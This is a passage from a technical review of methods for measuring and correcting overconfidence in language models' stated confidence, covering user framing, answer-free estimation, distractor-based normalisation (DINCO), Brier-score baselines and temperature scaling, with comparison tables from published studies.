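Platt scaling, a simpler method that uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to probability, lowered the ECE more than steering did in all four published comparisons. For Llama on PopQA, it lowered the ECE to 0.008. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so it is more useful for studying overconfidence than for correcting it in a commercial model.

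The correct answer had no special effect. In a control experiment on PopQA, the team replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of text. The examples are for a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which Qwen answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Fall in preference for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | 8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | 8.24 |
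| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | 7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | "board game" | 8.68 |

All four reduced the preference by about the same amount. The components therefore respond to which answer the model gave, but largely not to whether that answer is right. Part of this result may come from how the team selected cases. They chose wrong answers that the model was highly confident in, so almost any replacement might lower that confidence.

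The control also affects what the steering direction means. The direction is the difference between the model's own answer and a replacement, so it may partly represent how familiar an answer is.

### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, propose a different cause of overconfidence, which they call answer-independence. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B several answers to the same question and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible confidence scores. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 0.693 for sets with no overlap. Most differences were close to zero.

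The team also reports how many differences were at or below 0.1, but this threshold is loose. Suppose a model gives one answer 100% confidence nine times out of ten and 0% the other time, and gives another answer 100% half the time and 0% the other half. Its average confidence is 90% for the first answer and 50% for the second, but the divergence is only 0.10. The concentration near zero is therefore better evidence than the share at or below the threshold.

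In two further checks, based on attention and gradients, the answer tokens had little influence on the confidence score. When the team replaced the answer with blank padding tokens, the untrained models whose results they report still gave mostly high confidence.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model on pairs of answers. They took trivia questions that the model answered correctly and added a wrong answer sampled from the same model, which gave about 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, depending on the model. The training pushes the confidence score for the right answer above the score for the wrong one, and pushes the two average confidences to sum to 100%. It also includes the usual loss on the correct answer, to preserve the model's other abilities.

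| Model | Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 |

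Before training, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, the AUROC, which measures this separation, rose in all six rows. The improvement carried over to MMLU, although all the training questions came from TriviaQA. The trained models also gave much lower confidence when padding replaced the answer, so their confidence depended more on the answer than it had before.

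The training can make an accurate model underconfident. On SciQ, where the models' accuracy is usually above 90%, it raised Gemma's ECE from 0.049 to 0.142 and Llama's from 0.037 to 0.079.

The success of the training also does not prove that answer-independence is the main cause of overconfidence. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains confidence scores with a version of the Brier score, does not use contrasting pairs, yet it had a lower ECE than Seo and colleagues' method on TriviaQA for all three models. Their method had the lower ECE on MMLU for all three, so the pairs may help more on unfamiliar questions.

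### Reconciling the two findings

The cached-confidence study mostly compares different questions, while *ADVICE* compares different answers to the same question. A model's confidence could vary widely between questions but very little between answers to the same question. Suppose the average confidence for a question has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and confidence in different answers to a single question has a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of answer then explains 25/(400 + 25), or about 6%, of the variance. Such a model could store a confidence signal after each answer, and its confidence would still look almost independent of the answer.

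A model's stated confidence can depend on the answer without depending much on whether the answer is correct. In the replacement experiment with Qwen, a new answer could change confidence a great deal even when its correctness made little difference. Kim and Kang likewise found that models gave very low confidence to answers taken from unrelated questions but similar confidence to plausible right and wrong ones. The answers in *ADVICE* were mostly plausible, since they were either generated by the models or multiple-choice options.

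The two studies also used different models and prompts. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 in the cached-confidence study, while that of the smaller Gemma 2 9B, before training, had an AUROC of 0.527 in *ADVICE*. *ADVICE* also asked for the answer and the confidence in a single reply, so the confidence request was already in the prompt when the model answered.

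Removing the answer reduced confidence to the lowest label in the cached-confidence study but left it high in *ADVICE*. The two studies removed the answer in different ways, which may explain the difference, since a model may ignore padding but treat an averaged answer as nonsense.

An experiment on one model with one prompt could settle most of this. For each question, it would supply the model's own answer, the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer, an unrelated answer and both kinds of blank. The researchers would then:

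- report the change in average confidence in percentage points as well as the divergence
- calculate how much of the variation comes from the question and how much from the answer
- use a probe to check whether the activations after the answer change with the answer
- copy those activations between two answers to the same question and see whether stated confidence follows.

If the activations change and the stated confidence doesn't, the model evaluated the answer but lost that information before replying. If neither changes, the model made little use of the answer.

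### A direct test of ownership bias

None of these three studies varies which turn the answer appears in, so they provide only indirect evidence about ownership bias. The cached-confidence study always presents the answer in the prompt as one the model gave earlier, *Wired for Overconfidence* always puts it in the assistant turn, and *ADVICE* always puts it in the same reply as the confidence score. The closest evidence from model internals is Tsui's conversational-role direction, but that experiment measured whether models correct mistakes, not how confident they are.

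A direct test would combine the turn swap with activation patching. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate because it is the main model in the cached-confidence study, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large ownership bias in its stated percentages.

Both versions of the prompt would need matched wording, as in the cleaner turn-swap test, and a line break straight after the answer. The experimenter would record the activations at that line break in each version, then copy those from the assistant-turn version into the user-turn version, and the reverse. The share of the bias that moves with them is

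(patched confidence − user-turn confidence) / (assistant-turn confidence − user-turn confidence).

For example, if confidence is 70% in the assistant turn and 45% in the user turn, patching might raise the user-turn figure to 60%. The patched activations would then account for 15 points of the 25-point gap, or 60% of the bias. A small share would be hard to interpret, because patching this position recovered only 24% of the lost confidence in the original study.

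The order of the text helps separate two possible causes of the bias. The role marker comes before the answer, so it can affect the signal the model stores. The words "your answer" come later, in the request, so they can only affect how the model retrieves or uses that signal. If the wording creates most of the bias, the activations at the line break should be the same with either wording, and patching them should make little difference.

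Activations at the line break probably also represent whose turn it is, so patching would copy that information along with any confidence signal. As a control, the experimenter could copy activations between assistant-turn and user-turn cases that have the same stated confidence. If the model's confidence still changes, the role is affecting the later steps.

A simpler experiment would be to run the turn-swap test on Qwen2.5-3B with and without the steering from *Wired for Overconfidence*. If steering lowers confidence equally in both turns, the components raise confidence in general. If it mainly lowers confidence in the assistant turn, they probably contribute to ownership bias, provided that confidence in the user turn was also high enough to fall.

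## Rewording the request to lower overconfidence

The turn-swap test suggests a simple remedy for ownership bias, called user framing, which is to show the model its answer in a user turn before asking for its confidence. User framing changes only the prompt, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations and temperature adjustment requires a set of questions with known answers. Other researchers have tried asking for confidence before the model answers, or asking about rival answers as well.

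### User framing step by step

1. Ask the question as usual and save the model's answer.
2. Open a new conversation, so that the answer no longer appears in an assistant turn.
3. Write one user message that contains the question, any answer options and the saved answer.
4. In the same message, ask how likely "the answer" is to be correct, from 0% to 100%. Avoid the words "your answer".
5. Read the percentage in the reply. With access to token probabilities, ask whether the answer is true or false instead, and read P(True).

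User framing takes two calls per question, one more than asking for the answer and a percentage in a single reply. A follow-up question in the original conversation also takes two calls. But with user framing, if the answer depends on something earlier in the conversation, such as a document, the new message has to include it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested user framing only on questions with objective answers. Its effect on longer replies, such as a page of advice, is unknown.

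### How much user framing helps

The table gives the average ECE on MMLU for the six open-weight models, with the base models for comparison.

| Average ECE | Answer in the assistant turn | Answer in the user turn | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Verbal scale | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

User framing closed about half of the gap between the tuned and base models for P(True) and 83% of it for stated percentages. On the verbal scale, it left the tuned models better calibrated than the base models. But the base models' stated percentages were themselves poorly calibrated, and an ECE of 0.429 is still far too high for most uses.

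The Brier scores are also less encouraging. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.1875. With the answer in the user turn, the average was 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for stated percentages and 0.181 for the verbal scale. Only the verbal scale did better than that model, and the difference was small.

The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model and method | Assistant turn | User turn | Base model |
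|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 30B, verbal scale | 0.567 | 0.131 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 3 4B, P(True) | 0.655 | 0.403 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 4B, P(True) | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.164 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, stated percentage | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, verbal scale | 0.451 | 0.426 | 0.275 |

User framing made P(True) in Llama 3.1 70B almost perfectly calibrated but hardly changed the same model's stated confidence. In Qwen3 4B, it did almost nothing for P(True) but cut the ECE on the verbal scale from 0.545 to 0.134. User framing gave a lower ECE than the base model's in nine of the 18 combinations of model and method. If one way of asking gives a poor result, it is therefore worth trying another before giving up on user framing.

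These figures are for supplied options. On the open-ended version of MMLU, where the models wrote their own answers, user framing lowered the average ECE by 0.063 for P(True), 0.148 for stated percentages and 0.181 for the verbal scale.

### Asking before the model answers

If the model gives its confidence before it answers, there is no answer for it to favour. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) call this approach Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They show the model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, then ask it to answer them in a separate prompt.

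They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high school and college questions came from MMLU and the expert ones from GPQA. The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Model | Percentage stated with each answer | Score out of ten, estimated while answering | Score out of ten, estimated without answering |
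|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

These averages come from the published results for each subject, because the paper's column of averages swaps the values for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The 58.4% reduction in ECE that the paper reports for GPT-4o is therefore actually for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reduction for GPT-4o is 43%.

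The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, since both methods estimate a score for ten questions. Leaving out the answers lowered the average ECE for all three models. The drop was largest on hard questions, but on easy ones the method could make a model underconfident. In college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.014 with a percentage for each answer to 0.171 with the answer-free method.

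The team also tested GPT-4o on 100 open-ended questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The reported ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but the second figure can't be right. Average confidence was 25% and accuracy was 36%, so the ECE must be at least 0.11, the gap between them. The improvement is still large.

However, an estimate for ten questions doesn't tell a user which of the answers to check.

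Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, instead asked the model for a percentage for each question, both before and after it answered. The second request included the question and the model's answer, labelled "Your answer". This resembles user framing, except that the label attributes the answer to the model.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
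| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Asking for confidence after the model answered generally gave better results than asking before, especially for Claude on mathematics, where confidence stated before answering was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude on logic puzzles was the clear exception. Kale reached a similar conclusion with seven models and nine datasets in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), although the gains were mostly modest.

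These results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues compared answer-free confidence with confidence given in the same reply as the answer, while Kale always asked for confidence in a separate request. Some of the benefit of the answer-free method may therefore come from separating the confidence rating from the task of answering, which user framing also does. The models are also about two years apart.

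*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out another limit of confidence given before an answer. Every answer to the same question gets the same score, so the score can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

The advantage of asking for confidence before the model answers is speed. In the same study, a trained predictor that read only the prompt produced a confidence score for Qwen3-8B in 25 to 44 milliseconds, whereas waiting for the full response took tens to hundreds of seconds. Asking first is therefore most useful for deciding whether to look something up or send a question to a larger model.

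### Rating the alternatives separately

User framing leaves the total confidence in a question's four options well above 100%. Dividing each figure by the total, which is called normalising, corrects this. Suppose a model rates each option in a separate request:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 315% |
| Normalised confidence | 28.6% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 22.2% | 100% |

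The model gave option A 90%, but it gave almost as much to three other answers, and only one of the four can be right. After normalising, option A has about 29%, little more than the 25% expected from a random guess. If the model had given the other options 5%, 3% and 2%, the total would have been 100% and option A would have kept its 90%. Normalising can therefore separate two answers that had the same stated confidence, which a uniform reduction could not do.

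Open-ended questions don't come with a list of options, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model generate distractors, which are alternative answers that compete with its main one.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the high totals to suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic tends to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. They give the example of a model that is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, total confidence was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, as this explanation predicts.

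The normalised confidence is

c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ)

where c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i. The weight uᵢ is lower if other distractors mean the same thing, and dᵢ is lower if the distractor doesn't contradict the main answer. A small language model trained to recognise whether one statement implies or contradicts another supplies both weights. The "max" leaves the original confidence unchanged if the total is below 100%, since the list may not include the right answer.

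One of their examples asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with 100% confidence, but it also gave 100% to "A bomb" and "A stash of drugs", and 92% to "A set of keys". "A jar of pickles" and "A jar of pickled gherkins" each counted about half because they overlap. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 lowered confidence in "A gun" to 17%. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so normalising can also lower confidence in an answer that is nearly or fully correct.

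The weights are essential. Without them, the ECE for Qwen3-8B was 0.358, which is worse than not normalising at all (0.240).

The full method, DINCO, averages the normalised confidence with self-consistency, which is the share of repeated answers that match the main one. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA. The repeated-answers method used ten samples, and DINCO used five samples and five distractors.

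| Model | P(True) | Normalised P(True) | Repeated answers | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.129 | 0.065 |

DINCO had a lower ECE than plain P(True) for every model. Normalising alone raised the AUROC for all five models but made calibration worse for Qwen3-32B, perhaps because it turned overconfidence into underconfidence. DINCO used 32% more computation than answering each question ten times. For open-weight models, a version that generates and rates each distractor in one conversation reduced the extra computation to 10%, with similar calibration.

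The method also works on longer text if a program first splits the text into separate claims. For biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the ECE over individual claims was 0.076 with this method, compared with 0.433 with P(True).

The results are weaker when only text is available and the model has to list candidate answers in one reply, then state a percentage for each in a separate request. On SimpleQA with GPT-4.1, this version of DINCO had a lower ECE than repeated answers (0.161 against 0.220) but also a lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ECE was 0.079 against 0.170 and the AUROC 0.697 against 0.748. A user with only text access who mainly wants to find wrong answers would do better to ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree.

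The ratings can be of little use when the model rates every answer highly. For example, GPT-4.1 answered "2" when asked how many years a Tunisian mufti held office, but when asked about each number from 1 to 10 separately, it rated every one at either 80% or 100%. Normalising these ratings rightly lowers the confidence in "2" to 10%, but doesn't help identify which number is more likely.

In an independent test, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) found that DINCO gave a Gemma model an ECE of 0.408, worse than the 0.256 from the model's plain stated confidence. The paper proposes a competing method, but it also found that DINCO ranked answers better than the paper's own method on all four models tested, using about ten times the computation. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had good results with Gemma 3 4B, so the outcome probably depends on the set-up.

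### Showing the alternatives together

Rating each alternative separately takes many calls. It takes fewer to put all the candidates in one prompt, or to have the model list its best guesses with a probability for each. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tests a stricter version in which the model gives a probability distribution over the candidates. For open-ended questions, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) adds "None of the above" to the list to cover the probability of any answers left out.

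Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue against rating candidates together, because a model can use arithmetic to make its figures add up to 100%, which hides whether it would have accepted several incompatible answers if it had rated them separately. In their tests on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, asking for ten guesses with probabilities gave a lower ECE than plain P(True) in only three of seven cases, while DINCO gave a lower ECE than both in all seven. Xu and colleagues had better results with lists of guesses, which lowered the average ECE of all three of their models compared with a single stated percentage.

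*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports a much larger improvement from showing answer options. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when the prompt listed four possible answers. However, the list always included the correct answer, and accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. The results for GPT-4o-mini suggest most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 47% and its ECE fell from 0.750 to 0.320, which would imply that average confidence fell only from about 83% to 79%. The method also can't help a user who doesn't know the right answer, because nobody could guarantee that the list contains it.

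Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, avoided this problem by using only answers that the model generated. They sampled four answers to each question and asked the model to judge them one at a time, with or without the other candidates in the prompt. Including the other candidates raised the AUROC in 7 of 15 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 8.

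Adding a "None of the above" option was more useful. The model chooses among its four answers and this option, and a high probability on the option lowers the confidence score. This raised the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons. The method requires token probabilities, and its effect on calibration is unknown because the team measured only ranking.

### Choosing a method

| Access | Extra calls per question | Method to try first |
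|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | User framing with a stated percentage or verbal scale |
| Text only | About 10 | Repeated answers to find mistakes, or DINCO for a lower ECE |
| Token probabilities | 1 | User framing with P(True) |
| Token probabilities | 10 or more | DINCO |
| Either, with four fixed options | 4 | Rate every option in a user turn and normalise |
| Either, before the model answers | 1 | A percentage for the question alone |

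Adding the word "Wait" after an answer costs very little, but the evidence for it concerns correcting mistakes, not confidence.

No published study seems to compare user framing directly with answer-free confidence or DINCO. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, whose plain P(True) prompt resembles user framing because it presents the question with an unattributed "candidate answer". The ECE with this prompt ranged from 0.153 to 0.547 on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and DINCO lowered it for every model. This suggests that a good deal of overconfidence remains after moving the answer out of the assistant turn, and that comparing the answer with alternatives can reduce it further.

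The two methods could also be combined, but how much user framing adds would depend on the form of the ownership bias. Suppose a model's confidence in four options is 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% in the user turn. If the assistant turn multiplies every figure by 1.5, the total becomes 150%, and normalising brings the first option from 90% back to 60%, so user framing would add nothing. If the assistant turn instead adds 20 points to every option, the total becomes 180%, and normalising brings the first option from 80% down to 44%, which is too low. It would then be better to move the answers to the user turn before normalising.

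Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in both turns, so their existing data could show which pattern is closer to the truth.

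## Checking that the correction works

User framing usually reduces the ECE of an overconfident model, but so would subtracting 20 points from every confidence score. A lower ECE therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at judging its answers.

### What a constant answer scores

Consider a model that gives 25% to every option of every four-option question. It needs no knowledge at all, and it gets these scores:

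- ECE: all the judgements fall into one bin, where confidence is 25% and a quarter of the options are correct, so the ECE is 0.
- Brier score: the right option contributes 0.75² and each of the three wrong ones 0.25², so the average is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875.
- AUROC: every pair of right and wrong options is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise note that, on any dataset, a model can push its ECE toward zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score is harder to manipulate, so 0.1875 is a useful minimum standard for any method that covers all four options. The table compares user framing with this standard, using the MMLU figures from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

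| Method, with user framing | Average Brier score | Models that beat 0.1875 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.208 | 2 of 6 |
| Stated percentage | 0.352 | 0 of 6 |
| Verbal scale | 0.181 | 3 of 6 |

With user framing, five of the 18 combinations of model and method beat the constant, compared with one when the answer was in the assistant turn. But for all six models, assuming 25% would still work better than treating the stated percentages as probabilities.

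Confidence figures can be informative even when their Brier score is poor. If a model gave every right option 100% and every wrong one 60%, its Brier score would be 0.27, well above 0.1875, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1. But a Brier score as low as the 0.060 and 0.064 of the two Qwen3 models on the verbal scale with user framing is possible only if confidence separates right options from wrong ones well.

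The published figures also allow a rough check on whether user framing did more than lower confidence. Ignoring the floor at zero, taking k off every figure lowers the Brier score by

2k × (average confidence − accuracy) − k².

The gap in brackets can't be larger than the ECE, so using the ECE in its place gives an upper limit on how much a uniform cut can lower the Brier score. For example, Qwen3 30B started with an ECE of 0.676, and user framing lowered its stated percentages by 0.354 on average. A uniform cut of that size would lower the Brier score by at most 0.353, and the actual fall was 0.354. The table gives the averages for all six models.

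| Method | Actual fall in Brier score | Most that a uniform cut could explain |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Stated percentage | 0.195 | 0.191 |
| Verbal scale | 0.252 | 0.189 |

For stated percentages, user framing had almost the same effect on the Brier score as subtracting a fixed number of points from every figure, which would leave the AUROC unchanged. On the verbal scale, at least a quarter of the improvement came from something else, possibly better separation of right and wrong options or just a narrower spread of figures. For P(True), the effect varied by model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a uniform cut accounts for at most 0.013 of the 0.067 fall in the Brier score.

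Only an AUROC for each turn would settle the question, and the turn-swap paper doesn't report one.

When the experimenter scores only the chosen answer, a model that is right with probability a and always gives a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a). ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compared every model with the random guesser's 0.1875, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse, at 0.191. But it was right 67.3% of the time, and a constant confidence of 67.3% would have scored 0.220, so its stated confidence was of some use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by always giving its accuracy as its confidence.

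### A checking procedure

1. Collect questions from the real use, with answers that someone has confirmed, and split them at random into two sets.
2. Have the model answer them all once. Then ask for its confidence in those same answers with the old prompt and with the new one.
3. On the first set, choose the prompt, any numerical correction and the threshold.
4. On the second set, calculate the ECE and the AUROC for both prompts, and the average confidence for right and wrong answers separately.
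5. Check how many answers in the second set pass the threshold, and how many of those are right.

Separate averages for right and wrong answers make the difference easy to see. In this invented example, the model is right 70% of the time.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95% | 90% | 93.5% |
| Correction A | 71.5% | 66.5% | 70% |
| Correction B | 82% | 42% | 70% |

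Both corrections bring the model's average confidence down to its accuracy. Correction A subtracts 23.5 points from the confidence of every answer, so the mistakes are as hard to find as before. Correction B lowers confidence in wrong answers much more than in right ones, which helps a reviewer find the mistakes.

If the ECE falls and the AUROC stays the same, the new prompt helps users who read the percentages, but not a system that only sorts answers by confidence. If the AUROC falls, the new prompt's confidence figures are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and numerically correcting the old prompt's figures would be safer.

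The threshold has to be chosen with the exact prompt that the system will use, including the chat template. A 90% threshold chosen with answers in the assistant turn may reject almost all of them if they are moved to the user turn.

Results from one task may also be a poor guide to the next. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label instead of text. Its ECE was 0.063 when it labelled features of Indian English and 0.538 when it rated empathy in conversations. On the empathy task, it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items and was right on only 38% of those. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend labelling a small set of examples for each new concept before trusting a threshold.

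The size of the test set limits how precisely it can measure the correction's effect. If 200 answers pass the threshold and 90% of them are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about ±4 percentage points. For AUROC, the number of wrong answers usually matters most. With 350 right answers and 50 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has an interval of roughly ±0.06, so a small improvement could be due to chance.

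### Temperature scaling

If a model is still overconfident after a change of prompt, the simplest numerical correction is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used on their tuned model. With two options, such as true and false, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. At a temperature of 2, these become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, which is a confidence of 81%.

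| Original confidence | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At temperature 2 | 50% | 55% | 63% | 75% | 81% | 91% |

Researchers usually choose T by minimising log loss on questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* instead minimises ECE on 1,000 questions kept apart from the test. The method also works on stated percentages if the experimenter treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, although a reply of exactly 100% needs a cap because its odds are infinite.

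With two options, the correction can't change how answers rank by confidence. Higher confidence means higher odds, and raising all the odds to the same positive power preserves their order. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from medical exam questions, where the best temperature was about 47.9. The correction narrowed the range of the model's stated confidence from 50–100% to 50–62%. Calibration on average could improve, but accuracy at any given rejection rate stayed the same.

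With four options, temperature still can't change the order of the options within a question, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16 on one question and 0.50, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 on another. Its confidence in the top answer is slightly higher on the first question, but at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.38 there and only to 0.48 on the second. AUROC is therefore strictly unaffected by temperature only when there are two options, although *Causal Evidence* describes it as unaffected. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature can also improve ranking when experimenters apply it to the probabilities of individual tokens and group answers by meaning.

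Temperature scaling also cannot move a two-option probability from one side of 50% to the other, which matters when a model is confident and usually wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 valid conjectures, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351. Changing the temperature could at best bring its average confidence close to 50%, and a constant estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. A constant estimate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093.

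The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Platt scaling suits a case like this better than temperature scaling because it can lower every estimate as well as compress the range.

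*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to one dataset and a poor fit for others, so a temperature fitted on MMLU is no substitute for one fitted on the questions the model will actually be asked.

### Using the base model instead of labels

Questions with confirmed answers are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, avoid the need for them by using the base model, whose answer-token probabilities are usually well calibrated, as a guide. The method has four steps:

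1. Run the base and tuned models on the same unlabelled questions and read the probability each gives to every option.
2. Discard the questions on which their top answers differ.
3. Choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the remaining questions.
4. Apply that temperature to all of the tuned model's answers.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over questions:

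Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the base model's probability for option i and qᵢ is the tuned model's after scaling. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The second step matters because the base model's confidence applies to its own answer. Suppose the tuned model gives option A 95% on each of two questions with two options. The base model gives A 70% on the first and 40% on the second, where it prefers B. Fitting the temperature to the first question alone gives about 3.5, which turns 95% into 70%. Fitting it to both gives about 14.7, which turns 95% into 55%, the average of 70% and 40%. Tuning usually improves accuracy, so the tuned model is probably right more than 55% of the time, and this correction would make it underconfident.

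The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject.

| Tuned model | No correction | Base model as guide | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method did about as well as using labels, but the labelled sets for each subject were small, and more labels would probably have helped. The guide can also be a base model other than the tuned model's own. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. This still requires token probabilities from GPT-4o.

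Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among the answers that pass a fixed threshold. This accuracy can rise even if the correction doesn't rank the answers any better. With two options and a temperature of 2, the correction lowers a confidence of 95% to 81%, so a threshold of 81% accepts the same answers that a threshold of 95% did before. A threshold left at 95% accepts fewer answers, and those tend to be the more accurate ones.

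The method's main weakness is that it fits the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, so the tuned model is probably less accurate on the questions the method discards, and its answers there may stay overconfident. A small labelled sample of disagreements would be a good check. The method also depends on a well-calibrated guide, so it is a poor choice for stated percentages, which base models report badly.

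The benefit varied in later tests. *DiCal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.108 on MMLU with no correction, 0.078 with Luo and colleagues' method, and 0.029 with the paper's own variant of it. For a 32-billion-parameter model in the same paper, Luo and colleagues' method lowered the ECE only from 0.113 to 0.110.

### Models that are not overconfident

All of these corrections assume that confidence is too high. Where it is already too low, lowering it further makes calibration worse.

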